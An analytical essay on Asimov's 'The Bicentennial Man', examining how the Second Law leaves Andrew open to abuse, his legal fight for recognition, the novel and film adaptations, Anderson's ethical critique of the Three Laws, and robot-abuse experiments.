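# Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man" and how the Second Law exposes robots to abuse

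## The Three Laws and the attack on Andrew

Isaac Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) is a novelette about Andrew Martin, a household robot who discovers an unexpected talent for woodcarving, earns a fortune from it, wins his freedom in court and is legally declared a man on his two-hundredth birthday. Robert Silverberg expanded the story into a novel, *The Positronic Man*, in 1992, and Chris Columbus directed a film version with Robin Williams in 1999. Partway through the original, two strangers meet Andrew on a country road, make him undress and start planning to take him apart. He cannot refuse them because of the rules Asimov gave nearly all his fictional robots, above all the rule that they must obey human beings.

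The story began as a commission. In *The Semisesquicentennial Man*, a 2026 anniversary essay, Liptak recounts how Naomi Gordon, a science-fiction fan, approached Asimov in January 1975 about an anthology for the United States bicentennial. According to the film's press notes, Touchstone Pictures and Columbia Pictures' *"Bicentennial Man" Production Information*, ten writers were to contribute, and each story only had to seem inspired by the phrase "the bicentennial man". Asimov wanted to avoid 1976 itself, so he settled on a two-hundredth birthday, which meant either a very long-lived man or a robot. He finished before his April deadline, at nearly twice the length Gordon had asked for. The anthology never appeared. Gordon had family and medical troubles, some of the writers sent nothing, and some of the submissions were disappointing. Asimov repaid his advance and gave the story to the editor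 Judy-Lynn del Rey, who published it in *Stellar #2* in February 1976. It won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards for best novelette, and Asimov later included it in his collected robot stories, *The Complete Robot*.

The Three Laws of Robotics stand at the head of the text. In paraphrase they run:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey the orders of human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
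3. A robot must protect its own existence, provided that this conflicts with neither of the other two.

The exceptions in the Laws rank human safety above obedience, and obedience above self-preservation. Asimov first stated all three Laws together in "Runaround" (March 1942), and he credited the magazine editor John W. Campbell with formulating them in a conversation in December 1940. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Campbell thought they were already implicit in the stories Asimov had written. The Laws were meant to be reassuring. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) quotes Asimov saying he had grown tired of plots in which robots destroyed their creators and wanted machines designed by engineers, with appropriate safeguards. The engineers in his fiction therefore build the Laws into the positronic brain, the device that houses a robot's mind.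 Clarke borrows a comparison with human laws, which people can break, whereas a robot's circuitry physically prevents it from breaking the Laws of Robotics.

The force of an order matters too. The robot in "Runaround" is an expensive model with a strengthened Third Law. When its masters send it into danger with a casually worded order, it circles its target, unable to go on or turn back. A firmer order would have outweighed the Third Law. Tone and wording also matter in the attack on Andrew.

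### Order by order

By the time of the attack, Andrew has had no owner for years. A court has declared him free, and his former owner, Gerald Martin, whom he calls Sir, is dead. Sir's last order to him was to do as he pleased, but Andrew is still bound by the Three Laws. When Sir gave that order, his younger daughter, Little Miss, reassured him that the Laws still held, and Sir asked how, in that case, Andrew was free. Andrew can take even a courtesy as a command. When Little Miss's grown son told him that a free robot must call him George and not "Little Sir", Andrew complied because it was "phrased as an order".

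Andrew has also begun to wear clothes, and he is fully dressed when he sets out alone for the town library, leaving a note at home. The landmarks look nothing like the symbols on his map, and he gets lost and stops in open country. When two men of about twenty come across the field, he asks them the way.

They talk to each other about Andrew instead of answering him. The taller one works out from his clothes that he must be the free robot from "the old Martin place", and tells him to take them off. Andrew hesitates because no one has used that tone with him for so long that his Second Law circuits jam for a moment. The man repeats the instruction and adds "I order you", and Andrew slowly undresses.

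Next the tall man tells Andrew to stand on his head. Andrew starts to explain that the head is not meant for that, but the man interrupts, saying that it is an order and that Andrew can try if he doesn't know how. Andrew puts his head to the ground, tries to lift his legs and falls heavily. The third order is to lie there.

While Andrew lies on the ground, the two men discuss taking him apart. One wonders whether the robot will let them, and the other asks how it could stop them. The tall one pushes at Andrew with his foot, finds him heavy and decides that they would need tools. His companion suggests ordering Andrew to take himself apart and says, "It would be fun to watch him try." The tall man agrees but wants him off the road first, in case someone comes. George, who has found the note and gone looking for Andrew, then comes over a rise. Andrew sees him and would like to signal to him,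 but his last order was to lie there.

Nobody actually orders Andrew to dismantle himself. He tells George that the men were "about to" move him somewhere quiet and order him to dismember himself. Many summaries wrongly say that they gave the order. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* (2005), writes that the bullies ordered Andrew to undress and then to dismantle himself, and a blog review, *"The Bicentennial Man" by Isaac Asimov* (2014), makes the same mistake. The plot summary in Writing Atlas' *The Bicentennial Man* describes this correctly.

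Asimov's narrator states that Andrew could not have stopped the men from dismantling him if they had ordered him forcefully enough not to resist. The scene does not show Andrew obeying an order to destroy himself. That he would have had to dismantle himself if ordered to is an inference from the Laws, though a fairly safe one. Clarke also infers that under the Second Law a robot apparently has to comply if a human tells it not to resist destruction, to bring its destruction about, or even, "within the limits of paradox", to dismantle itself. (The paradox is presumably that it would lose the use of its hands before it had finished.) Clarke notes that in other stories Asimov lets a robot disregard an order to self-destruct if obeying would harm a human being, and that robots are generally free to ask what an order means. Andrew tries to query an order only once, about his head, and is given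 a louder order in response.

### Why he could not refuse

Five separate things make Andrew vulnerable on that road. Four come from the Laws and one from his freedom, and fixing one would not fix the others.

The Second Law requires Andrew to obey any human being, so two strangers have the same standing as the family he has served for three generations. Asimov does allow one order to take precedence over another. When Andrew was new, the elder Martin daughter ordered him to play, and he objected that he had a prior order from her father. She replied that her father had merely hoped he would do the cleaning, which was "not much of an order", and her order prevailed. When Andrew meets the strangers on the road, no Martin has told him to keep his clothes on or to ignore strangers. No one in the story treats Sir's old instruction that Andrew do as he pleased as a defence, though it might look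 like one. In another of Asimov's stories, which Clarke discusses, robots conclude that they must obey a person "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order, but Andrew has no such test to apply.

A robot must also obey an order that damages it, unless obeying would harm a human being. No human being is hurt when a robot undresses, falls on its head or is taken apart. The novelette opens with the same gap in the Laws. Andrew, who by then looks human, asks a robot surgeon for a damaging operation. The surgeon answers that it must not inflict damage, and Andrew replies that this rule protects only human beings and that he too is a robot. A broad reading of the First Law might have given Andrew grounds to refuse the men's orders. Clarke points out that Asimov counts hurt feelings as harm in another story, about a mind-reading robot that tells people whatever they want to hear, and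 Little Miss would certainly have grieved for Andrew. Asimov does not have Andrew think of this argument, and the men would probably not have waited to hear it.

The narrator gives the direct reason Andrew could not have resisted: the Third Law, self-protection, ranks below the Second, obedience. If the Third Law had ranked higher, Andrew could have refused to let anyone dismantle him, but he would still have had to undress. The Third Law protects only a robot's existence, so changing the ranking would not have prevented the humiliations in the scene.

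The First Law would prevent Andrew from fighting back even if the men had never given an order. He could not defend himself "without possibly hurting them", and the mere thought makes him quiver where he lies. Clarke, working from the wording of the Laws, has the survival instinct fail only where self-defence would *necessarily* injure someone, so a robot with enough speed and dexterity could fend people off harmlessly. For Andrew, the possibility of injury is enough to rule out self-defence. He could have run away without hurting anyone, but the order to lie still keeps him from doing so.

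The last cause of the attack is Andrew's freedom. The men reason that a robot with no owner could be theirs as much as anyone's, and that no one can object because "We're not damaging property." An owned robot would have been just as unable to refuse them, but its owner could have complained about the damage, and the thought of that might have held them back. They first ask George whether Andrew is his robot, and when he replies that Andrew is no one's, they ask what business it is of his. The court had removed the protection Andrew had as property and put nothing in its place. His clothes, which he wore because he was free, also let the men recognize him.

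### George's bluff

George is much too old to fight, and the tall man, who calls him "pudgy", asks whether he plans to attack them. George says he doesn't need to. He tells the two men that Andrew has been with his family for over seventy-five years and values them above anyone else. He says he will tell Andrew that the men are threatening his life and plan to kill him, and will ask Andrew to defend him. He then asks whether they know what will happen to them when Andrew attacks.

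The threat relies on the First Law's inaction clause. A robot that believes a person is about to die must act, and if it can save one human being only by hurting another, it has to weigh the two. Clarke finds conflicting passages on this in Asimov's fiction. One robot tells a human that if that person's safety conflicts with someone else's, it must guard the person it is speaking to. Elsewhere Asimov rules out any judgement about who deserves to live: a robot may not harm a human being, "variety skunk or variety angel". George's claim that Andrew would choose him is thus not absurd within Asimov's world, and the two men cannot check it.

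He then announces that he is in danger and orders Andrew to move towards them. Andrew walks, and the men run.

George's claim of an emergency never deceived Andrew. He tells George afterwards that he could not have hurt the men, because he could see that they were not attacking anyone. A robot in this story goes by what it observes, and a human being's word that there is an emergency does not suspend the First Law. George answers that he never ordered an attack. He only told Andrew to move, a harmless order that the Second Law obliged Andrew to follow, and "Their own fears did the rest." Andrew asks how people can fear robots, and George calls it a disease that mankind has not yet cured. Anderson takes that fear to be why the men wanted to destroy Andrew, which goes further than George, who is explaining only why they ran.

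The rescue therefore depended on a friendly human who happened to arrive in time and could also give orders, rather than on any protection Andrew had. It also depended on the two attackers not knowing how firmly the First Law would have restrained Andrew.

### A law or two for humans

George is inclined to let the matter drop, since the men did no damage, but his mother, Little Miss, now eighty-three, replies that they might have. She tells him to set up a test case, get the legislature to act and go to the World Court if necessary. George plans the strategy and leaves most of the court work to his son Paul and the other junior partners in his law firm. Andrew suggests working on public opinion, arguing that courts and legislatures will not exert themselves for robots while people are afraid of them. George begins giving public speeches.

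George tells a convention of news editors that if the Second Law entitles people to unlimited obedience in anything that does not harm a human being, then any person has a fearsome power over any robot. Because the Second Law outranks the Third, that person can order a robot to damage or destroy itself "for any reason, or for no reason". George asks whether this is just. He says we would not treat an animal that way, and we feel that even an inanimate object that has served us well has some claim on us. A robot, he adds, can reason and joke with us. He concludes that people should have the decency never to give an order that harms a robot unless human safety absolutely requires it. Since robots have three laws to protect men, he asks whether it is too much that "men have a law or two to protect robots".

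The duty George proposes falls entirely on the people who give orders. He leaves the Second Law unchanged and does not ask the manufacturers to build robots that can refuse. He also speaks only of harm, and an order to undress in the road might not count. Asimov seems to have liked the idea outside the story too. Renstrom reports in *Isaac Asimov's Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary* that he later suggested "laws of humanics", one of which would forbid human beings to harm robots.

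The campaign partly succeeds, despite opposition from the company that makes the robots, which fears that people may not want to buy a machine with rights. The World Legislature passes a law that forbids robot-harming orders under certain conditions. Asimov does not define "robot-harming orders", but the examples in George's speech are orders that make a robot damage or destroy itself. Little Miss learns of the vote on the day she dies. Asimov describes the law as "endlessly qualified" and its punishments as "totally inadequate", though it does establish the principle.

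Andrew trusts the new law protecting robots more than his lawyer, Paul, does. When he next comes to town alone and Paul asks whether he had any trouble, Andrew says he expected none because his rights are protected. Paul has already told him that the law is unenforceable "at least under most conditions", and warns that he will run into trouble again if he goes on wearing clothes. Asimov doesn't give Paul's reasons, but the attack suggests some. The men wanted Andrew off the road before they went any further, so there would have been no witness. Their order to lie still kept him from signalling to a friend, and they could as easily have ordered him to keep quiet afterwards. The law also doesn't change Andrew's brain, so he still has to carry out a forbidden order even though the person who gives it now commits an offence.

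## Andrew's legal case in the story, the novel and the film

The law restricting orders that harm robots came partway through a legal campaign that began with Andrew's earnings. His carvings were good enough to sell, and Little Miss objected when her father, Sir, gave them away. She wanted buyers to pay Andrew for them. Sir put half the proceeds into an account in Andrew's name, then asked his lawyer, John Feingold, whether that was legal. Feingold knew of no precedent. He suggested a trust, which would put "a layer of insulation" between Andrew and a hostile world, and otherwise advised Sir to do nothing and let anyone who objected sue. No court ruled that a robot could own property, but nobody took the money from Andrew, and he spent it on his own repairs and upgrades.

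By the time Sir has a grandson, Andrew has saved nearly $600,000 and offers all of it for his freedom. Sir takes this badly and warns that a court will notice the money and may decide that a robot has no right to earn any. Andrew thinks even the chance of freedom is worth the risk.

Opponents bring a class action, and their attorney argues that "freedom" means nothing when applied to a robot because only a human being can be free. Little Miss tells the judge that for some twenty years the family has not given Andrew an order he might not have carried out of his own accord, but that they could order him to do anything, as harshly as they liked, because he belongs to them. She adds that they would lose nothing by freeing him and that it would mean a great deal to him. The judge is sympathetic but reluctant to overturn the assumption that only a man may enjoy freedom. Andrew then says that only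 someone who *wishes* for freedom can be free, and that he wishes for it. The judge rules that nobody may withhold freedom from an object whose mind is "advanced enough to grasp the concept and desire the state". The World Court eventually upholds the decision.

That test concerns what a mind can do and ignores what it is made of. The judgment ended the Martins' ownership of Andrew, but they and everyone else could still give him orders. Little Miss had reassured her father that Andrew wanted only "a form of words" and would stay loyal because loyalty was built in.

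### The brain as owner

Andrew's next claim is against his manufacturer, U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men. He wants an android body, with synthetic skin and tendons in place of metal. The company has built such bodies but never sold them, because a market survey found that they looked too human. Andrew bases his argument on the company's practice of replacing robots after twenty-five years. The company needs the owner's consent for a replacement, and it now writes that consent into its leases. Andrew owns himself, so he asks for his own replacement.

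The company's president, Harley Smythe-Robertson, points out that if the company replaces Andrew, the owner to whom it must deliver the new robot will no longer exist. Paul, Andrew's lawyer, replies that Andrew's personality resides in his positronic brain, the one part that no one can replace without creating a new robot. He argues that the brain is therefore the owner and the rest of the body is its property.

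Paul backs this up with a threat to sue. He says people humiliate Andrew for wearing clothes, and refusing him a human-looking body would prolong the humiliation. Paul concedes that the existing law does little about this, because vague offences are hard to prosecute when the people deciding the case don't much disapprove of them, but an unpopular monopoly is a clearer target. Andrew has to approve these tactics, which he sees as lying, blackmail and badgering a human being. He hesitates for a full minute and tells himself that none of it is physical harm. He could not have agreed if he had read the First Law as covering hurt feelings.

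The company gives in and then changes what it makes. It had already reacted to Andrew's woodcarving by designing brains that were more precise and less adaptable. Now it starts building huge central brains, each of which uses microwaves to control between a dozen and a thousand robots that have no brains of their own. U.S. Robots claims that this is more efficient, but Paul considers it a backlash against Andrew, since the brain will have no body it could want changed and the body will have "no brain to wish anything". Andrew thinks it dangerous to make so many robots depend on a single brain. By his next visit to the company, perhaps thirty per cent at most of the robots on Earth still have their own brains.

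The freedom ruling covered any object with a sufficiently advanced mind, so the manufacturer has found a way to produce very few such objects. This also does away with most of the robots that someone could abuse as the two men abused Andrew, and it does so without giving any robot a right. (The central brains might pass the judge's test, but nobody in the story asks.)

### A lawsuit meant to fail

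Andrew continues to alter his body. He designs a combustion chamber that will let him eat and breathe, and offers U.S. Robots the use of his patents, which also apply to human prosthetics, if it will operate on him. The devices make him famous. On the Moon he directs twenty human scientists who follow his orders without question, and the robots there defer to him as they would to a man. Simon DeLong, who now heads the family law firm, tells him that he is already a human being *de facto*. Andrew wants to be one *de jure* as well, which would require an act of the World Legislature.

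Andrew's lawyers bring a suit denying that anyone has to pay debts to a person with a prosthetic heart, arguing that a robotic organ takes away the person's humanity and constitutional rights. They argue the case skilfully but deliberately lose at every stage, each time forcing the court to make its decision as broad as possible. After years of appeals and millions of dollars, the World Court rules that a human body remains human no matter how many artificial parts it has. The case also wins over the public, since everyone hopes to get prosthetics if they need them to stay alive.

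But the court has used the brain as its criterion. A human brain is made of organic cells, while Andrew's is made of platinum-iridium. Paul won Andrew his new body by arguing that Andrew is his brain. That argument now counts against Andrew, because it means he cannot exchange his brain for another and remain Andrew. Asimov made a similar point about people in his essay for *Cyborg*, a robot novel by William F. Wu. He argued that an artificial kidney need only do its job, but an artificial brain would have to replicate the original exactly, including its memories, for the person to remain the same.

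Andrew asks Chee Li-hsing, the legislator who has taken up his cause, whether the law could define a brain as anything capable of a certain level of thought. The test for humanity would then be close to the one that freed him. She says this won't work because people made his brain, whereas human brains develop, and that difference will be enough for anyone determined not to count robots as human. She says the remaining opponents are driven by emotional antipathy, although they give other reasons.

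### Arranging to die

Andrew decides that the real obstacle is his immortality. Human brain cells must eventually die, while his own pathways have lasted nearly two centuries without perceptible change. He reasons that people can bear their own mortality only because everyone shares it. They don't mind how long a machine lasts, but they could not tolerate an immortal human. He therefore arranges an operation that will slowly drain the potential from his brain and leave him about a year to live.

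Andrew asks the robot surgeon from the novelette's opening scene to operate because he trusts no human surgeon to do it. He gets round the First Law by saying that he too is a robot, then says firmly, "I order you to carry through the operation on me." The narrator explains that this was enough to activate the Second Law, since the order came from someone who looked so much like a man. The surgeon therefore has to accept that Andrew is a robot it may harm, yet obey him as it would a man.

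Andrew uses the Second Law to his advantage when he overcomes the robot surgeon's reluctance with a firm tone, much as the tall man on the road overcame Andrew's. The comparison is limited, because the surgeon is not the one who gets hurt and has told Andrew that obedience is its pleasure. Still, Andrew is ordering a robot to inflict fatal damage on a robot. George had campaigned against orders of that kind, though he was hardly thinking of a robot who ordered the damage to himself.

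Li-hsing protests that arranging to die violates the Third Law. Andrew replies that he had to choose between the death of his body and the death of his aspirations and desires. He considers the second the greater death, and says that accepting it to keep his body alive would have violated the law.

Andrew's defence is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Law. Neither of its exceptions applied, since no human being was in danger and no one had ordered Andrew to die. His defence works only if "existence" includes his hopes as well as his survival, and even then it is weak. A robot that can last for centuries can wait for a friendlier legislature, and dying would end its aspirations too. Andrew also tells Li-hsing that if the sacrifice fails, it will at least end his striving, which fits poorly with the claim that he is protecting his aspirations.

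In Andrew's defence, Li-hsing had told him that one more defeat would mean giving up the whole attempt, so waiting may have looked hopeless. And if a positronic brain physically cannot break the Laws, Andrew's going through with the operation suggests that his brain had accepted his reading of them. He also had a simpler defence that he doesn't mention, which is that Sir's only standing order to him was to do as he pleased, and the Second Law outranks the Third.

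### What recognition leaves in place

Andrew's sacrifice wins over the public after everything else he has done has failed to. On the two-hundredth anniversary of his construction, the World President signs the act and declares him the Bicentennial Man. He dies with Li-hsing beside him, trying to hold on to the thought that he is a man, but his last thought is of Little Miss.

At their first meeting, Li-hsing had asked Andrew what rights he could want that he did not already have, and he named the right to life. A human being could be executed only after due process, but anyone in authority could have a robot dismantled simply by ordering it. The law on orders that harm robots was many decades old by then and evidently did not prevent this. Li-hsing warned him that if the dispute became too heated, people might decide that dismantling him was the easiest way to settle it. Legal recognition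 as a human being would entitle him to due process.

Andrew's legal case does nothing about the Second Law. Nobody in the story removes the Laws from Andrew's brain, and he never asks anyone to, though he has surgeons rebuild almost everything else. It is difficult to judge how strongly the Laws still bind him near the end. As a newly free robot, he obeyed George's mere preference about a name. Much later, the research director at U.S. Robots advises him against an operation and says "Remain as you are", and Andrew tells him that the company has no choice but to operate. Li-hsing urges him to let his life be, and he refuses. But both remarks are closer to advice than to commands. No stranger gives him a harsh order again, so readers never find out whether he could have refused one like the earlier order to stand on his head.

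Andrew keeps the last operation secret from Li-hsing and his lawyers because he is sure someone would stop him. A firm enough order might have stopped him. When Li-hsing hears what he has done, she tells him to undo it, but the damage is already irreversible.

### *The Positronic Man*

The 1992 novel, *The Positronic Man*, largely keeps this structure. According to Publishers Weekly's review, it follows the novelette step by step, keeping whole sentences and paragraphs intact and adding scenes for length. Silverberg also gives more detail about Andrew's opponents. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, they include a labour federation that fights his freedom because it fears for human jobs, which puts it on the same side as U.S. Robots. The novel ends with the World President's handshake and leaves out Andrew's death.

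In Asimov and Silverberg's novel, *The Positronic Man*, Andrew still decides to go to the library, the errand on which two men stop him in the novelette. The novel follows the novelette so closely that it almost certainly keeps the attack. Its opening chapter also states the danger more bluntly. In the novelette, Andrew asks the surgeon whether it minds that he can make it stand up, sit down or move left and right. In the novel, he adds that it must take orders from any human being, even "a child, a fool, a boor, a rogue", and that it would disassemble itself limb by limb if he ordered it to. The two men only talked about giving such an order, but Andrew, who is bound by the Laws himself, says that a robot would carry it out. The surgeon replies that it would gladly perform acts that Andrew regards as degrading, and that they would not seem degrading to it.

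### The 1999 film

Columbus's film omits the attack and moves the abuse into the home. The elder daughter, Miss, orders Andrew to jump from an upstairs window, and he has to obey. According to the Touchstone Pictures/Columbia Pictures press notes, her father, Sir, responds with a rule that the family must treat Andrew as a person, although he is technically property. The film therefore shows a robot seriously damaging itself on command, which is only threatened in the novelette. Like George's remedy, Sir's rule places the duty on the people who give the orders, but it applies to one family and lasts only as long as Sir insists on it.

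The fall has a lasting effect. TV Tropes' *Bicentennial Man* describes a later scene in which Sir invites Andrew to look at the view from a thirty-seventh-floor window. Andrew's eye twitches as it did after the fall, and he won't come any closer. The page describes this as disobeying a direct order. But a casual invitation is a weak order, and in "Runaround" a weak order did not overcome a strong Third Law.

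Accounts conflict on whether a court frees Andrew in the film. In the press notes, a court decides that it cannot deny freedom to a being with a mind advanced enough to desire it so passionately, which is very close to the judge's ruling in the novelette. According to TV Tropes, Sir banishes Andrew when he asks for freedom, no court case follows, and the courts appear only in the last twelve minutes. SF Encyclopedia's *Bicentennial Man* also describes Sir making the freed Andrew leave home, and mentions no court. The more detailed accounts of the finished film are probably right, and the press notes may reflect the original story or an earlier script. If so, Andrew's freedom in the film is a private gift and sets no precedent for other robots.

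The film also changes Andrew's case for being recognized as human. He wants recognition partly so that he can marry Portia, Little Miss's granddaughter, and a human inventor, Rupert Burns, makes him mortal. Andrew therefore no longer uses the Second Law to order a robot surgeon to arrange his death. SF Encyclopedia treats his choice to become mortal as an explicit violation of the Third Law.

The critics' consensus on Rotten Tomatoes is that a bad script ruins *Bicentennial Man* and leaves it "dull and mawkish". A review of the film on Encyclopedia.com criticizes Columbus for falling back on sentiment and platitudes when the film deals with immortality and the rights of artificial beings.

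The film's other two scenes about obedience involve Burns's own robot, Galatea. Andrew alters her personality so that she stands up for herself, and she complains furiously about having to wait on Burns. Burns begs Andrew to change her back because she has stopped doing any work, and according to TV Tropes, Andrew agrees. At the end of the film she is nursing Andrew and Portia. Andrew dies while the World President is still announcing his recognition, and Portia asks Galatea to switch off her own life support. Galatea hesitates, but obeys when Portia says it is an order. The First Law should have overridden that order, since obeying it would kill a human being. One could argue that keeping Portia alive against her will was the greater harm, but nobody in the film does, and SF Encyclopedia notes that the breach passes without comment.

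## The case that obedience laws are wrong

George's remedy for the attack was a law restraining the people who give robots orders, but Anderson thinks the fault lies in the Three Laws themselves. She makes her case in a 2005 paper, a revised version published in 2008 and a 2011 chapter. She argues that if a robot has moral standing, meaning that it counts in its own right when others decide what is right to do, the Laws make it a slave. If it doesn't, the Laws still let people be cruel to something that resembles a person, which may make them crueller to one another. Either way, she concludes, the Laws are a bad basis for machine ethics, the study of how intelligent machines should behave.

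Anderson reads the story partly as American history. Asimov wrote it for the bicentennial, and one of his characters mentions groups who had to fight for full human rights. Anderson compares the two men's treatment of Andrew to the indignities that white Americans inflicted on enslaved African Americans. She also claims, most recently in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011), that Asimov rejected his own Laws in this story. That is more than the text supports, since neither Andrew nor George tries to change the Laws.

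### If the robot is like Andrew

The philosopher Peter Singer calls prejudice in favour of one's own species "speciesism". To find out whether people could justify such a prejudice against machines, Anderson checks whether Andrew has each characteristic that philosophers have proposed as necessary for moral standing.

Anderson begins with sentience. The utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought that what matters is whether a being can suffer, not whether it can reason or speak, since a grown dog does both better than a newborn baby. Singer agrees. As evidence that Andrew can enjoy things, Anderson cites his explanation that carving makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily, a feeling that fits how he has heard Sir use the word "enjoy". As evidence that he can suffer, she cites his asking the judge "Would you wish to be a slave?" and his quivering as he lies on the ground in front of the two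 men. She concedes that all this takes "a bit of a stretch". The evidence of suffering is especially weak. Andrew's question to the judge shows a preference, which is not the same as pain. He quivers at the thought of defending himself, so he may be recoiling from the idea of hurting the men rather than from what they might do to him.

Immanuel Kant held that only self-conscious beings have moral standing. Anderson cites Andrew's exchange with the robot surgeon, in which Andrew names himself as the patient ("Upon me"), as evidence that he is self-conscious. In her revised version, she reports an objection from Christopher Grau, who thinks Kant probably meant a richer kind of self-consciousness that includes autonomy and a grasp of the moral law, which saying "me" would not demonstrate. The passage in which Andrew spends a full minute deciding whether he can approve of Paul's threats against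 the company might be better evidence.

Michael Tooley argued that a being can have a right only if it can have an interest that the right would further. A being that could not desire to go on living, for instance, would have no right to life. This is the closest parallel Anderson draws with the story, because Andrew tells the court "I wish for freedom" and the judge then frees him on much the same principle.

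Tibor Machan reserved rights for moral agents, beings whom others expect to behave morally, and thought that only humans qualified. Anderson objects that this would exclude young children and that it confuses having rights with having duties. She thinks Andrew passes the test anyway. To be morally responsible, an agent must intend what it does and be able, in some sense, to do otherwise. She finds both in Andrew's creative ways of following the Laws, such as his claim that arranging his own death complied with the Third. The more freely he can interpret the Laws, the less they bind him, which is in tension with the charge that they enslave him. But it doesn't contradict that charge, because a slave can be responsible for what he does with the little latitude he has, though Andrew had almost none on the road.

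Mary Anne Warren distinguished persons from human beings and listed six criteria for being a person: sentience, emotionality, reason, the ability to communicate on indefinitely many topics, self-awareness and moral agency. The other philosophers had already proposed or considered all of these except emotionality. Andrew shows little emotion, and the only clear instance Anderson sees is when he whispers "Little Miss" as he dies. Anderson gives the criterion little weight because emotions so often keep people from acting morally, as they do with the legislators who vote against Andrew.

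Passing all these tests does not quite prove that obedience wrongs Andrew. Tooley and Machan each state a necessary condition for having rights, and a being could meet it and still lack them. Bentham and Singer treat sentience as enough only for a being's suffering to count, and many people who accept that a dog's suffering counts still train their dogs to obey. DeGrazia, in *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), bases moral status on having interests, then considers basic moral status, rights and respect for autonomy separately. Anderson often writes "moral standing/rights" as if they were one thing. The charge of slavery needs the stronger claim that Andrew has rights, and her best support for it is that he has nearly everything on Warren's list and also asks to be free.

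Andrew is fictional, so Asimov can tell readers what he feels. Anderson admits that it would be difficult to establish any of these characteristics in a real machine, because a sceptic could always reply that someone had programmed it to behave that way. In the story, Little Miss answers this doubt by telling her father that she doesn't know what Andrew feels inside, but that she doesn't know what her father feels either. If someone's reactions are like your own, she says, you can't ask for more. Anderson agrees that behaviour is all we have to go on, but points out that a machine can mimic it.

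Later work has not settled whether an AI can be a person. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Full Rights Dilemma*, calls an AI's personhood "debatable" when it is reasonable to think both that it might be a person and that it might not. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025), he predicts that nobody will settle these questions within twenty years and says that even a century is optimistic.

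### If the robot has no standing

Kant thought that animals exist for human ends, yet he opposed cruelty to them. Someone who is cruel to animals, he said, "becomes hard also in his dealings with men." He thought that if a dog has served its master faithfully, the master ought to keep it until it dies, because this kindness helps him fulfil his duties to people. Kant called such duties indirect because, although they concern animals, people owe them to humanity.

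Anderson applies this to robots. She argues that Kant would have condemned the two men even if Andrew had no more moral standing than a dog, and that he would have condemned the Laws for allowing the abuse. She makes clear in 2008 that she is not endorsing Kant's view of animals or robots, only showing what follows if they lack standing. She also thinks the story supports Kant, because the men abuse Andrew and then call George "pudgy" when he arrives. In her view, mistreating a robot has led to mistreating a human being.

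The insult to George is poor evidence that mistreating a robot makes people treat humans worse. Two men who would strip and topple a stranger's robot for fun were probably rude already, and George was interfering with them. Kant was also describing how a person's character hardens, which presumably takes longer than a few minutes. And because Asimov made the scene up, it can illustrate this effect but can't show that it exists. Anderson says the argument grows stronger the more a robot resembles a human, and she describes Andrew as humanlike in function and appearance. But at the time of the attack he still had his metal body, and his clothes were the most human thing about his appearance.

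If Kant was right about cruelty, people have a good reason not to abuse robots, but it doesn't follow that robots should be able to refuse orders. A law against orders that harm robots, if anyone could enforce it, would meet the concern without changing the Second Law. Anderson comes close to conceding this in a note, where she writes that the Laws, strictly speaking, give humans neither permissions nor obligations, but that without other principles it is natural to take them as licensing a permissive attitude. The legislature in the story supplies another principle. Anderson also accepts that Kant would let people make such machines serve human ends, provided nobody mistreated them. So if robots have no moral standing, her argument rules out cruel orders but not harmless ones like "make the tea".

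### Evidence on cruelty to robots

Whether abusing robots hardens people is an empirical question. The best-known experiments on robot abuse come from Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues in Eindhoven, who adapted Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. Milgram had participants give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for making mistakes. The participants didn't know that the shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. In *Robot Abuse* (2005), Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues replaced the actor with a robot.

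*Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) gives the fuller account. Twenty students and employees of the university taught the robot word combinations and raised the shock by 15 volts after each one. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms more violently, begged them to stop and complained that the shocks hurt. If a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to go on. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but all 20 reached the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the version of Milgram's experiment that the researchers copied. The comparison is loose, because Milgram's participants belonged to another time and place and nobody at Eindhoven shocked a human actor. Because everyone reached the maximum, the experiment also could not show how much further they would have gone.

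In a second experiment, 25 design students spent three minutes guiding a small crawling robot with a flashlight. The experimenter then handed them a hammer and told them to kill it, supposedly so that it wouldn't pass on its genes to the next generation of robots. The researchers had adjusted the light sensors to make some robots look stupid. A robot's apparent intelligence affected how many times the students hit it (p = 0.045), but did not significantly affect the damage. The groups were small. A camera fault also left two thirds of the recordings without sound, so Bartneck and Hu could not measure how long people hesitated.

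People do not always comply so easily. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes an experiment in which participants worked with a robot and then had to switch it off. The robot protested to 43 of them, in some cases saying that it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen refused, and the other 30 took on average twice as long as people whose robots had said nothing. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* covers another study, in which 40 volunteers watched clips of a robot that cried and choked when someone abused it. They became physically agitated and reported negative feelings afterwards.

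These reactions give Kant's argument some support, because it only works if people respond to robots somewhat as they respond to living things. The Eindhoven results count against it. If people distinguish sharply between robots and humans, cruelty to robots may not lead to cruelty to humans.

*Why do children abuse robots?* (Kanda, Nomura and colleagues, 2016) studied children who mistreated a robot in the hallway of a shopping mall. The children insulted it, kept blocking its way and sometimes kicked and punched it. The researchers interviewed those who had behaved worst. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brscic and colleagues, 2015) looked at how a robot could get away from such children. Neither study shows whether the children went on to treat other children worse. Both suggest that changing the Second Law could prevent only some abuse, since a child can kick a robot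 without giving it an order.

Kant's premise may well be true, but there is little evidence for it. None of these experiments measured how participants treated people afterwards, which is the step his argument depends on. A proper test would assign some participants to abuse a robot and others to treat it decently, then compare how the two groups treated people, preferably over months. Ethics approval for such a study would be hard to get, and people tend to behave well when they know they are being watched. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 works and found little empirical data, most of it from a few psychological studies of people's attitudes towards robots and other artificial entities. They searched the literature in August and September 2020, too early to include work on today's chatbots.

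### Robots that want to serve

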